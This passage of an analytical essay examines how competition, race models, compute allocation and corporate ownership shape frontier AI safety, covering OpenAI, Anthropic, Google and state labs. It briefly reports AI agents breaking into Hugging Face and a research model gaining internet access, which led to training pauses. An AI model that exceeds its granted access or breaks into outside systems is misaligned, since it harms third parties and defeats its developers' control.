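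Restricting developers' access to chips could therefore make AI safer in a crowded market but more dangerous in one with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. However, buyers would then depend on fewer suppliers, which Satz counts as a form of vulnerability. It is also hard to tell whether today's market is above or below the critical size, because that depends on the chance of doom, and experts disagree widely about that chance.

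The model may also explain why a chief executive would call for regulation while spending billions on faster development. A firm that would prefer a slower race may be unable to slow down alone, so it wants a rule that binds everyone. Bueno de Mesquita says that such calls "need not be interpreted solely as acts of public-minded restraint", though they aren't necessarily attempts to keep out smaller competitors either.

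### Releasing too early or waiting too long

Competition can also delay a release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or test it first. A firm that releases before its rival keeps a larger share of the market, because its users' questions and corrections help it improve the product, and customers who have built their work around the product find switching inconvenient.

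An invented example shows how their model can produce a race to the bottom. If the product is safe, the whole market would earn $1 billion a year. The technology has a 10% chance of being unsafe, in which case an accident would cause $10 billion in damages. Releasing this year therefore loses $100 million on average. A year of testing would reveal any danger. The two firms' products use the same methods, so either both are safe or neither is. A firm that releases first keeps 70% of the market in the second year.

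If both firms test first, each expects to earn $450 million over the two years. If only one releases early, it expects $530 million and its rival expects $270 million. If both release early, each expects $400 million. So both release untested products, although each would earn more if both tested.

If an accident would cost $11 billion rather than $10 billion, a firm does best to wait if it expects its rival to wait, and to release if it expects its rival to release. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". A believable assurance that the other firm will wait is enough to prevent it. At $10 billion, such an assurance would fail because each firm would profit from breaking it.

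The opposite problem, too few early releases, arises when testing reveals little and firms can learn much more by releasing a product. Their combined profits might then be highest if both released early, but each would rather wait and learn from the other's accident. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the outcome in the model changes from a race to the bottom to too few early releases, and finally to neither firm wanting to release early. A race is also more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, as frontier models tend to be.

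The benefit of learning from a rival's release depends on a firm being able to prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. When the harm is irreversible, as it can be with a model whose weights are public, releasing too early is the more serious danger.

Choi and colleagues also work out what share of the harm from an accident a firm should pay for. If consumers gain $3 for every $1 of the firm's profit, it should pay for a quarter, because it keeps only a quarter of the benefit. Making it pay for all the harm would discourage releases that benefit society overall. But a quarter of a $20 trillion catastrophe is $5 trillion, more than three times Anthropic's valuation. Even the right level of damages would not remove the advantage of going first, so Choi and colleagues think there may be a case for regulating releases directly.

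Competition has a better effect in Tsoy's model, where rivalry between the businesses that use AI generally makes them spend more on safety, although the developer may spend too little. Too much competition can still be harmful, because it reduces the profits that pay for safety. Charging by the token, as Anthropic often does, discourages use, so the developer spends less on safety than it would if it charged a subscription.

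The two models differ partly because Tsoy's has only one developer, and so no race to release an AI system. Competition could therefore give travel agencies more reliable chatbots and also make an AI-assisted pandemic more likely, because developers would rush to release first.

### An experiment with 338 people

Models like these assume that people respond to incentives in a calculating way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed 338 people playing a simple race online. Each person played a company competing with one other. In every round, the players chose between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5.

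An unsafe move also earned more immediately. It earned 2.4 points if the rival played safe and 2 if the rival did not, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe move. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of unsafe moves, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had played unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance of a setback.

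Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90% than with one of 60%, but they found no difference. People who took bigger gambles in a separate test did not make significantly more unsafe moves. The researchers later added a 10% group, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether its members took more or fewer risks than the others.

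The researchers then searched the data for other patterns and found that the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made one. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either move, this would raise the chance of an unsafe one from 50% to about 70%. But some pairs may have taken more risks throughout. An analysis that allowed for this found a much smaller effect, which fell just short of statistical significance.

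The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind causes risk-taking, is weaker still. When both players had just played safe, those a step further behind were more likely to play unsafe, but the result was barely significant. It did not hold for players who had just made an unsafe move. The experiment does give some support to the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking.

The game also leaves out the main reason for worrying about frontier AI, which is that it could harm people outside the race. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The players chose for themselves, whereas a developer's managers answer to a board, investors and regulators. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how competitors react to each other than about how willing a company would be to endanger the public.

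### Whether competition can raise standards

Competitors that copy one another might copy good practices too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it was part of the reason for founding Anthropic. He asks people who join the company because of a responsible practice to tell the employers they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. He compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

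This is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety. But it is the recollection of a chief executive whose company benefits from it. An outsider could test it by comparing when companies lost recruits over a practice with when they adopted it. If companies usually adopted the practice before losing recruits, or if those that lost none adopted it just as often, hiring would not explain the adoption.

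How much a developer gives up by adopting the practice also matters. A company that publishes a longer safety report because its rival did gives up very little, and might publish one even during a race to the bottom. Better evidence against such a race would be a developer delaying a profitable model because a rival had delayed a similar one, with no law requiring either delay. The clearest sign of a race to the bottom would be a developer dropping an expensive safeguard soon after a competitor released a model without it. Developers' record under pressure is mixed.

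Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside every leading developer is a recent test of whether rivals will copy one company's safety commitment. He committed Anthropic to giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever its rivals did. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes an independent external auditor or evaluator for each company. The rivals may have been following Anthropic's example, but the president signed the accord too, so the companies may have been trying to please the government or avoid stricter rules. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and leaves companies free to develop as fast as they like. A more convincing test will come when an evaluator's findings would delay an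 important release.

Even if rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, the overall effect could be harmful. Amodei accepts that commercial competition causes a race to the bottom. He also admits that a race to the top works best when the company that is ahead leads it, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic's example made every model slightly safer but brought dangerous models a year closer, counting the practices rivals had adopted would show only the benefit. Amodei now wants laws that limit the speed of development, which suggests that he does not expect a good example to be enough.

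### What more safety research would cost

A developer needs the same chips to improve its models, make them safer and serve paying customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses this tradeoff to estimate what a developer would give up by doing more safety work. Its model covers a period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that people lose control of AI.

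The table shows how the developer divides its computing power at full speed and how it could divide it if customers gave up some of their share for safety research.

| Use of computing power | Full speed | More safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities | 50% | 50% |
| Safety research | 5% | 14.8% |
| Serving customers | 45% | 35.2% |

Customers lose 22% of their computing power but only 11.5% of the value they get from it, because Gan assumes that the least valuable uses are cut first. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, ten percentage points of computing power would be worth almost $1 billion a quarter. The developer might lose more than that in sales if it moved that much away from customers. Gan's model has no prices, so it estimates the value customers lose but not the developer's lost profit.

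The same sacrifice achieves more if the developer makes most of it early, because safety knowledge gained at the start protects against all later dangers. Customers also lose less, since computing power is worth more to them once the models have improved. With this timing, a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed falls to 51%, and a 25% chance falls to 14%.

The developer could instead take the computing power from capability research. Each percentage point taken delays the end of the period by about three days, which gives safety researchers more time. It reduces the danger by 25% more than a point taken from customers, but customers then wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for the chips that capability research frees up when the period ends. Taking computing power from customers now sacrifices less if all of those chips can serve customers, while taking it from capability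 research sacrifices less if none can.

The answer also depends on how much computing power goes to customers. Gan reports that serving paying customers accounts for at most 27 to 38% of Anthropic's spending on computing. At the lower figure, capability research would be the cheaper source for safety research even if customers could use every chip freed from it. So a developer might be able to pay for more safety research without serving its current customers any less, though its next model would arrive later.

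The fall from 75% to 51% depends mainly on Gan's assumption about how well safety research works. He takes the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with its judgment that strict safety rules would reduce the risk to 40%. He treats those rules as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, and sets the productivity of safety research to match. He also assumes that half of the usual safety learning happens without dedicated computing power, that safety knowledge never becomes outdated, and that the danger ends when the period does. His result shows what extra safety research would achieve if these judgments were right, but it is not evidence for the judgments themselves.

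### What happens when rivals keep racing

That calculation also assumes a single developer that follows a regulator's instructions. Gan's other model has three competing developers, and calculates how much safer a month's delay must make the world before one of them will accept it. Gan measures danger as accumulated hazard, on a scale where 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. The reduction a developer requires is

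*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

*N* is the number of developers and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a reward is worth if it comes a month later. *κ* measures how much a month's lead helps in winning the market, and *π* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it creates. With Gan's figures, this gives

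3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825

A rule binding all three developers could be based on the discount rate alone, since none of them could gain a lead. If the rule were set to maximise their combined value, a reduction of 0.0025 would justify a month's delay, which is 33 times smaller than the reduction needed without the rule. Under such a rule, the period lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. But the developers spend only 0.06% of their computing power on improving capabilities, so the rule is close to a ban on capability research.

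If one developer cut its capability research this far on its own, its rivals would reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, only about a quarter of the improvement from the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues are more hopeful, and expect rivals to slow down when one firm makes a convincing commitment to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is large compared with what each developer keeps whether it wins or not, and they speed up if the prize is smaller.

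Requiring more safety research has a limited effect if developers can still race. In Gan's model, making every developer spend 25% of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54%, because developers put the other 75% into capabilities and leave none for customers. A real company could not do this for long, since it needs sales to pay for its chips. Gan leaves sales out of the developers' goals, so his model omits two effects of commercialisation. Serving customers slows capability research in the short run by using chips, but the revenue speeds it up later by paying for more of them.

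The model also does not prove that competition makes developers hurry. Gan assumed that three competing developers spend 50% of their computing power on capabilities, and he chose the value of *κ* to produce that result. The importance of competition also depends on the level of danger. Competition for the prize explains about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, but about 44% if the chance is 25%. In the second case, most of the rest comes from each developer ignoring the danger it creates for the others.

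The assumption that safety researchers learn during a delay matters even more. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow development. The case for restraining competition in this model therefore depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured well.

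## Whether corporate form and ownership change what developers do

An AI developer's managers, directors, shareholders and staff may want different things, though economic models of the AI race usually treat the developer as a single player that wants to win. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual legal forms so that people with no duty to maximise profit could overrule the managers. These arrangements make AI safer only if those people hear about a danger in time and can act on it without destroying the company.

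The table compares the formal powers under four kinds of ownership.

| Form | Who can overrule management | Who can enforce the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation (Google) | The board, and founders with extra votes | Nobody |
| Public benefit corporation under a charity (OpenAI) | The charity's directors | The charity's directors, two states' attorneys general and large shareholders |
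| Public benefit corporation with a trust (Anthropic) | The board, which the trust and the founders choose between them | The trust and shareholders |
| State programme | Ministers or the legislature | The legislature, courts and voters |

### Google and the limits of an ordinary corporation

Google belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. Its shareholders elect the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. But Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, describes Alphabet as a pioneer of shares that give founders most of the votes even though they own a minority of the company. The other shareholders therefore could not outvote Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, whether the two wanted to sell a model or withhold it as too dangerous.

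Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, but nobody can sue it for failing to do so. Google also featured its old motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, where it had no legal force, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

An ordinary corporation does not have to release every model that would make money. Courts give directors wide freedom to decide what is good for the company in the long run, which usually includes avoiding a disaster. The legal form matters more when the public interest and the shareholders' interest clearly conflict. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. He argues that the offer was so high that the directors' duty to shareholders required them to accept it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person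 to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public interest as well.

Such directors may put the public first, but it is hard to make them. Jens Dammann, a law professor at the University of Texas, points out in Marketplace's *Understanding OpenAI's for-profit restructuring* that public benefit corporations do not always keep their promises. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, even after an AI accident. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

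### OpenAI's path from charity to company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with no shareholders. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. The charity's directors controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to increase the investors' profits.

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, apparently in part because of concerns about safety. He returned within a week, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity. About 700 of the 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft. The directors had the legal right to choose a new chief executive, but OpenAI could hardly have operated if most of its staff had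 left.

According to The Elysian, OpenAI proposed at the end of 2024 to give its charity shares in place of control over the company. After criticism and months of negotiation with California's attorney general, OpenAI adopted a more limited restructuring in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion.

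The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can veto major transactions. Its safety committee can block anything the company does that affects safety or security, and on those matters the company's directors must ignore investors' interests. Neither Google nor Anthropic has given an outside body so much formal power over safety.

In practice the Foundation is not very separate from the company. It has appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board, so most of the people who would have to overrule the board also sit on it. Quartz's *Water is wet. Grass is green* calls the Foundation's control "largely ceremonial", because OpenAI can't survive without keeping investors happy and paying its researchers in shares. The Foundation also has a large financial interest in the company. If it still owned 26% at OpenAI's later valuation of $852 billion, its stake would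 be worth more than $220 billion, and a safety decision that halved the company's value would cost the Foundation about $110 billion that it could have spent on good causes.

### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was one of its main early donors, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity" and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted a court to remove Altman and undo the restructuring. Reports of the damages he sought range from $79 billion to $150 billion. Musk also runs xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyers called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

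On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Musk said he did not understand what was happening until 2023, but OpenAI presented evidence that by 2018 he had agreed it would probably need a for-profit arm to attract major investors. The judge accepted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reported that day that an antitrust claim remained unresolved and that Musk's lawyers planned to appeal.

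The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity. Even if Musk had sued in time, the court might not have undone the restructuring. The judge had earlier called his request to block it "extraordinary and rarely granted", and Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes her as deeply hesitant to undo the work of public officials. Outside enforcement of OpenAI's mission therefore rests mainly with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities on the public's behalf. They got OpenAI to leave the Foundation in control, but they have many other cases and probably could not review each decision to train or release a model.

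### Anthropic's share offering and its trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI before its boardroom crisis and chose a different structure. That structure's first big test came on 19 November 2026, when the company's shares began trading. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion, including $26 billion from a private sale to Microsoft, Google and other companies. It ended the day worth $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

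Buying these shares gives the public little control. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many other shares the company issues. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, they decide by majority how to use it. Any four of them can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares.

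Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the company, is supposed to make sure that Anthropic serves the public as well as its shareholders. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and, since October, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The trust's share carries no right to dividends and the trustees cannot sell it, so they gain nothing when Anthropic's value rises. In this respect the trust is more independent than the OpenAI Foundation.

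According to Boston 25 News, the trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors by itself, and the founders effectively choose another three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can appoint four directors, which is true only if that committee consents to the fourth. If the other six directors split evenly over a dangerous model, the deciding vote would therefore belong to someone acceptable to both the trust and the founders.

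The trust also cannot make everyday decisions. Gadinis points out that if the trust disagreed with management, it would have to go to the trouble of replacing directors, and it might not be able to replace a majority.

Anthropic can dissolve the trust if all seven founders agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve. Employees have special shares for votes of this kind, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis of the prospectus. They receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity.

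### What Anthropic told investors

In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors there was "no assurance" that its safeguards would be adequate, or that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. It also warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests and lower the share price. Investors who bought shares anyway have little ground to complain if Anthropic later delays a model for safety reasons. This partly answers Friedman's objection that managers who pursue social goals are spending other people's money.

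But Anthropic did not promise to make such sacrifices. Mowshowitz thinks it played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, so it would look more like a normal company. He takes Anthropic to mean that it will slow development only if the whole industry does. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes a plan to have AI systems improve their successors and states that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company that believes this will find it very hard to pause alone.

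Anthropic's contracts may restrict it more than its new shareholders do. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company must pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under deals it cannot cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, more than the $35 billion Anthropic earned in the 12 months to September. But it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the share sale, so it could afford to delay one model for several months, though not to stop growing for several years.

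### Whether mission directors do too little or too much

Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, worries that the trust will be too weak. Suppose the trustees want to hold back a very advanced model for two months of extra tests. Tallarita told NPR that the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". They would have a strong financial reason to do so, since each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion and the staff hold an estimated $232 billion in shares.

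The requirement that all seven founders agree is a safeguard, because one dissenter could save the trust. But the seven have worked together for years, and NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an opinion column, cites former employees who found it hard to question the company's view of existential risk. If the founders all believe humanity is safer with Anthropic in the lead, they might sincerely agree to overrule trustees who want to slow the company down.

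The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, although nothing compels them to. A founder with $20 billion who kept the promise would still have $4 billion. Founders also still have a reason to want a higher share price, because it means more money for the causes they support. So do employees who earn their special votes through charitable pledges.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his colleague Idan Reiter accept that the people who protect a company's mission may give in to investors, but they think these guardians may also do too much. They call them "agents without principals" because the guardians answer only to themselves. Shareholders can measure profit and replace directors who fail to produce it, but nobody can measure benefit to humanity in the same way, so it is hard to reward guardians for achieving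 it or to prove that they have failed.

Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to an independent board that could overrule Unilever to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. In 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. The board's decision had harmed investors and led to the opposite of what the board wanted.

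Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors did the same in 2023. In a summary of the paper that EIN Presswire republished, they note that researchers known for caution, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, later left to start competing companies. Their departures may have made OpenAI less safe.

Two cases are limited evidence, and Fried has worked as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper. The OpenAI case also fits Tallarita's worry at least as well. The directors failed because employees and Microsoft could reverse their decision, which suggests that the directors had too little practical power. If the staff had stayed, investors might have lost money, but the directors would have achieved what they wanted.

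In May, Fried and Reiter expected Anthropic to avoid such a crisis because a large enough majority of its shareholders could dismiss the trustees, a power they called a "kill switch". Since the offering, ordinary investors have needed the agreement of all seven founders to use it. The founders are now much like Fried and Reiter's guardians, since investors cannot remove them from control. Unlike the trustees, they will lose a great deal of money if the company fails.

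Amodei replied to such concerns on the day of the listing. He said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and "will not bend to either business nor political pressure". He also said the money raised had put the company in a stronger position to do the right thing, and a company with plenty of cash can indeed refuse a bad deal more easily than one about to run out. But his promise to take as long as necessary goes further than the prospectus, at least as Mowshowitz reads it, and investors and courts will probably give the prospectus more weight.

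### When developers have held back

Developers have sometimes given up money or time for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. Businesses badly wanted it, so selling it generally would have brought in a lot of revenue. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with extra safeguards, so the restriction delayed wide sales by about two months.

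Anthropic may have lost less by restricting the model than it seems. In *AI #166*, Mowshowitz reported that the company wanted to expand access from about 50 companies to about 120, but that the White House was in effect blocking this, partly because officials feared the government would not get enough use of the model. That fear suggests computing capacity was scarce, in which case Anthropic could not have served everyone anyway. The restriction was also good publicity for a company that markets itself as careful. Even so, Anthropic chose to restrict the model before any law required it and before the model had caused a public disaster.

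OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the following months. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, so the second pause led to at least one lasting change.

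These pauses delayed OpenAI's research, but customers could still use ChatGPT, so the company kept earning money. The pauses also came after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI deserves some credit for pausing, but it may simply have feared another break-in. The pauses show that it was willing to lose a few weeks once something had gone wrong, but not whether it would give up a year's lead to prevent a danger that had not yet appeared.

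Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, is better evidence that a developer can put principle before revenue. The department wanted to use AI for any lawful purpose. By April 2026 Google had accepted this and also agreed to change or remove safety barriers on request, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic had refused to go that far, and the government had labelled it a supply chain risk, which can cost a company business well beyond one contract.

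The firmer views of Anthropic's leaders about military uses of AI seem a simpler explanation for the dispute than the company's corporate form. Google is an ordinary corporation, but OpenAI is a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, and it also avoided the label. Anthropic's legal form may still have made it easier for its leaders to act on their views, because shareholders would have found it harder to object.

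### When developers have fallen short

Developers have also failed to keep promises that would have cost them money. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superhuman AI. Fortune reported the next year that the team responsible never received anything close to that. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic.

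Anthropic has faced similar criticism from its own staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Amodei responded by calling for the whole industry to slow down. The Los Angeles Times reports that METR, an independent evaluator, has since found that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, largely because AI is doing more of the work.

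In an interview on the day of the listing, Amodei compared this progress to a driver who used to go at 60 miles per hour and could now go at 200. He suggested driving at 90 instead and using the rest of the gain to build the model properly. If Anthropic does this, it will give up most of the extra speed but, by his figures, still move 50% faster than before. Whether that is slow enough depends on how quickly safety research is progressing.

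The developers' written policies leave them a lot of freedom. Stelling and colleagues gave the policies low scores and found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Most of the 12 companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision. Several measure the risk of their own models relative to competitors' models. If every company did this, each could relax its standards because the others had.

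Policies also contain little about who inside the company would challenge a risky decision. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was 0%, while Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. Banks and airlines have had such arrangements for decades, so setting them up is not a difficult technical problem. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would have an overall score of 54%, three times the median.

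Anthropic, the only one of the 12 with a trust like this, had the highest overall score, but it was only 34%, so such a trust doesn't guarantee a strong policy. One company is also too few to tell whether the trust caused the better policy or whether founders who worried about safety created both.

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on this claim. If it is right, the OpenAI Foundation's power to block unsafe work did not prevent a serious failure, probably because directors who meet occasionally do not see the details of each test. The White House accord has the same weakness because it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the right to receive the results, as Görgen (2026) points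 out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*.

### Whether financial interest always wins

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say with what they do. Lévesque finds that all three settle conflicts in favour of financial interest, and that the need for capital pushes them to do so. This finding is the most direct challenge to the idea that corporate form matters. The three companies have different forms, and OpenAI has changed its form over time, so they should behave differently if form had a large effect.

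*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a 2025 article in the Harvard Law Review, discusses "amoral drift", a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use for the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure. OpenAI's history supports this idea. Its 2019 subsidiary and 2025 restructuring both made it easier to raise money, and most of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 lost their seats. xAI, once a public benefit corporation, has given up that status.

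The evidence about Anthropic is weaker. Lévesque cites its operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026 as a sign of financial pressure. But that was less than 4% of Anthropic's revenue, and its cash and investments were about a hundred times the loss. Its contracts and competitors are more convincing sources of pressure.

Three companies are also too few to separate the effect of corporate form from the effects of what they have in common. All three are American, hire from the same small group of researchers and need enormous amounts of computing power. A trust might restrain a company that needed less capital, but there is no such company among frontier AI developers.

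Financial interest probably does not win every time. Anthropic's refusal in the defence dispute is one exception, and the restricted release of Mythos may be another. One could object that both served Anthropic's long-term financial interest by improving its reputation. But almost any act of restraint might improve a company's reputation. If all such acts count as self-interest, no evidence could ever show that a company had put its mission first.

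In the announcement *Coming Soon* (2026), Lévesque makes the more modest claim that corporate structure alone does not force companies to keep their public promises. The evidence supports this well. Corporate forms allow directors to hold back, but whether they do depends on who the directors are and how much it would cost.

Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put the mission first, but also to give outsiders new ways to hold companies to their commitments. For example, while Anthropic was private, shareholders needed 2% of its shares to sue over its public benefit duty, a stake that would be worth $35 billion at the price on the first day of trading. Now that it is listed, they need only $2 million worth of shares. A pension fund or a group of wealthy activists could meet that threshold, but courts usually defer to directors who have considered a decision carefully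 and have no conflict of interest.

Shareholder campaigns are less promising, because the founders can outvote everyone else. Investors at Meta, whose founder Mark Zuckerberg has similar control, spent years raising concerns at annual meetings about children's safety while the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion in a settlement over those concerns. Securities law may be more useful, since a listed company that misleads investors about its safety practices can face lawsuits and penalties. Gadinis also expects the public to learn much more about Anthropic now that investors will be asking questions. Their questions might reveal a weakened safeguard sooner, but will mainly be about dangers to the share price.

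### Whether state ownership would be safer

If investors push developers to take risks, a government could remove that pressure by developing frontier AI itself. But state managers can be reckless even without shareholders to please, as the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters showed in 1986.

The Soviet state designed, built and ran the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Ukraine. On 26 April 1986, one of its reactors exploded during a safety test. Soviet specialists had known since 1983 that inserting the control rods, which are supposed to slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up. They had not fixed the fault or made its importance clear to the operators. Nobody had a profit to protect, but admitting the problem would have embarrassed powerful institutions and interrupted the electricity supply. No independent regulator had the power to shut the reactors down.

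The private company that owned the reactor at Three Mile Island also made serious mistakes, but a strong containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. Chernobyl had no comparable building. American regulators required private owners to pay for such buildings, while the Soviet government owned its reactors and would have had to impose that expense on itself.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is a more complicated case, because profit played a part but the pressure to launch came from NASA, a public agency that was struggling to keep to an ambitious schedule. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching because cold weather could stop rubber seals from working. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into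 its flight, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position to accommodate a major customer.

A state AI laboratory could have similar problems. Its managers might rush to impress a president or beat a foreign rival, and could keep accidents secret on national security grounds. The defence dispute also suggests that a government may want fewer safeguards than a company does. Citizens could vote the government out, but they would first need to know what had happened.

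State ownership would still remove some dangers. A public laboratory would not have to release a model early to pay for its chips, and its researchers would have no shares to protect. It could publish safety research without worrying about helping competitors. The state could also raise taxes to compensate victims, while a bankrupt company may have no money to do so, though governments often restrict people's right to sue the state. These advantages are smaller when a laboratory's main temptation is military power rather than money.

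Proposals for public AI differ in how much for-profit development they would replace. The *Public AI White Paper* calls for affordable public access to AI and for "ultimate control of development" to rest with the public. This could mean a public alternative alongside private companies, as public broadcasters operate alongside commercial ones. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* would instead take all AI research and development away from for-profit companies.

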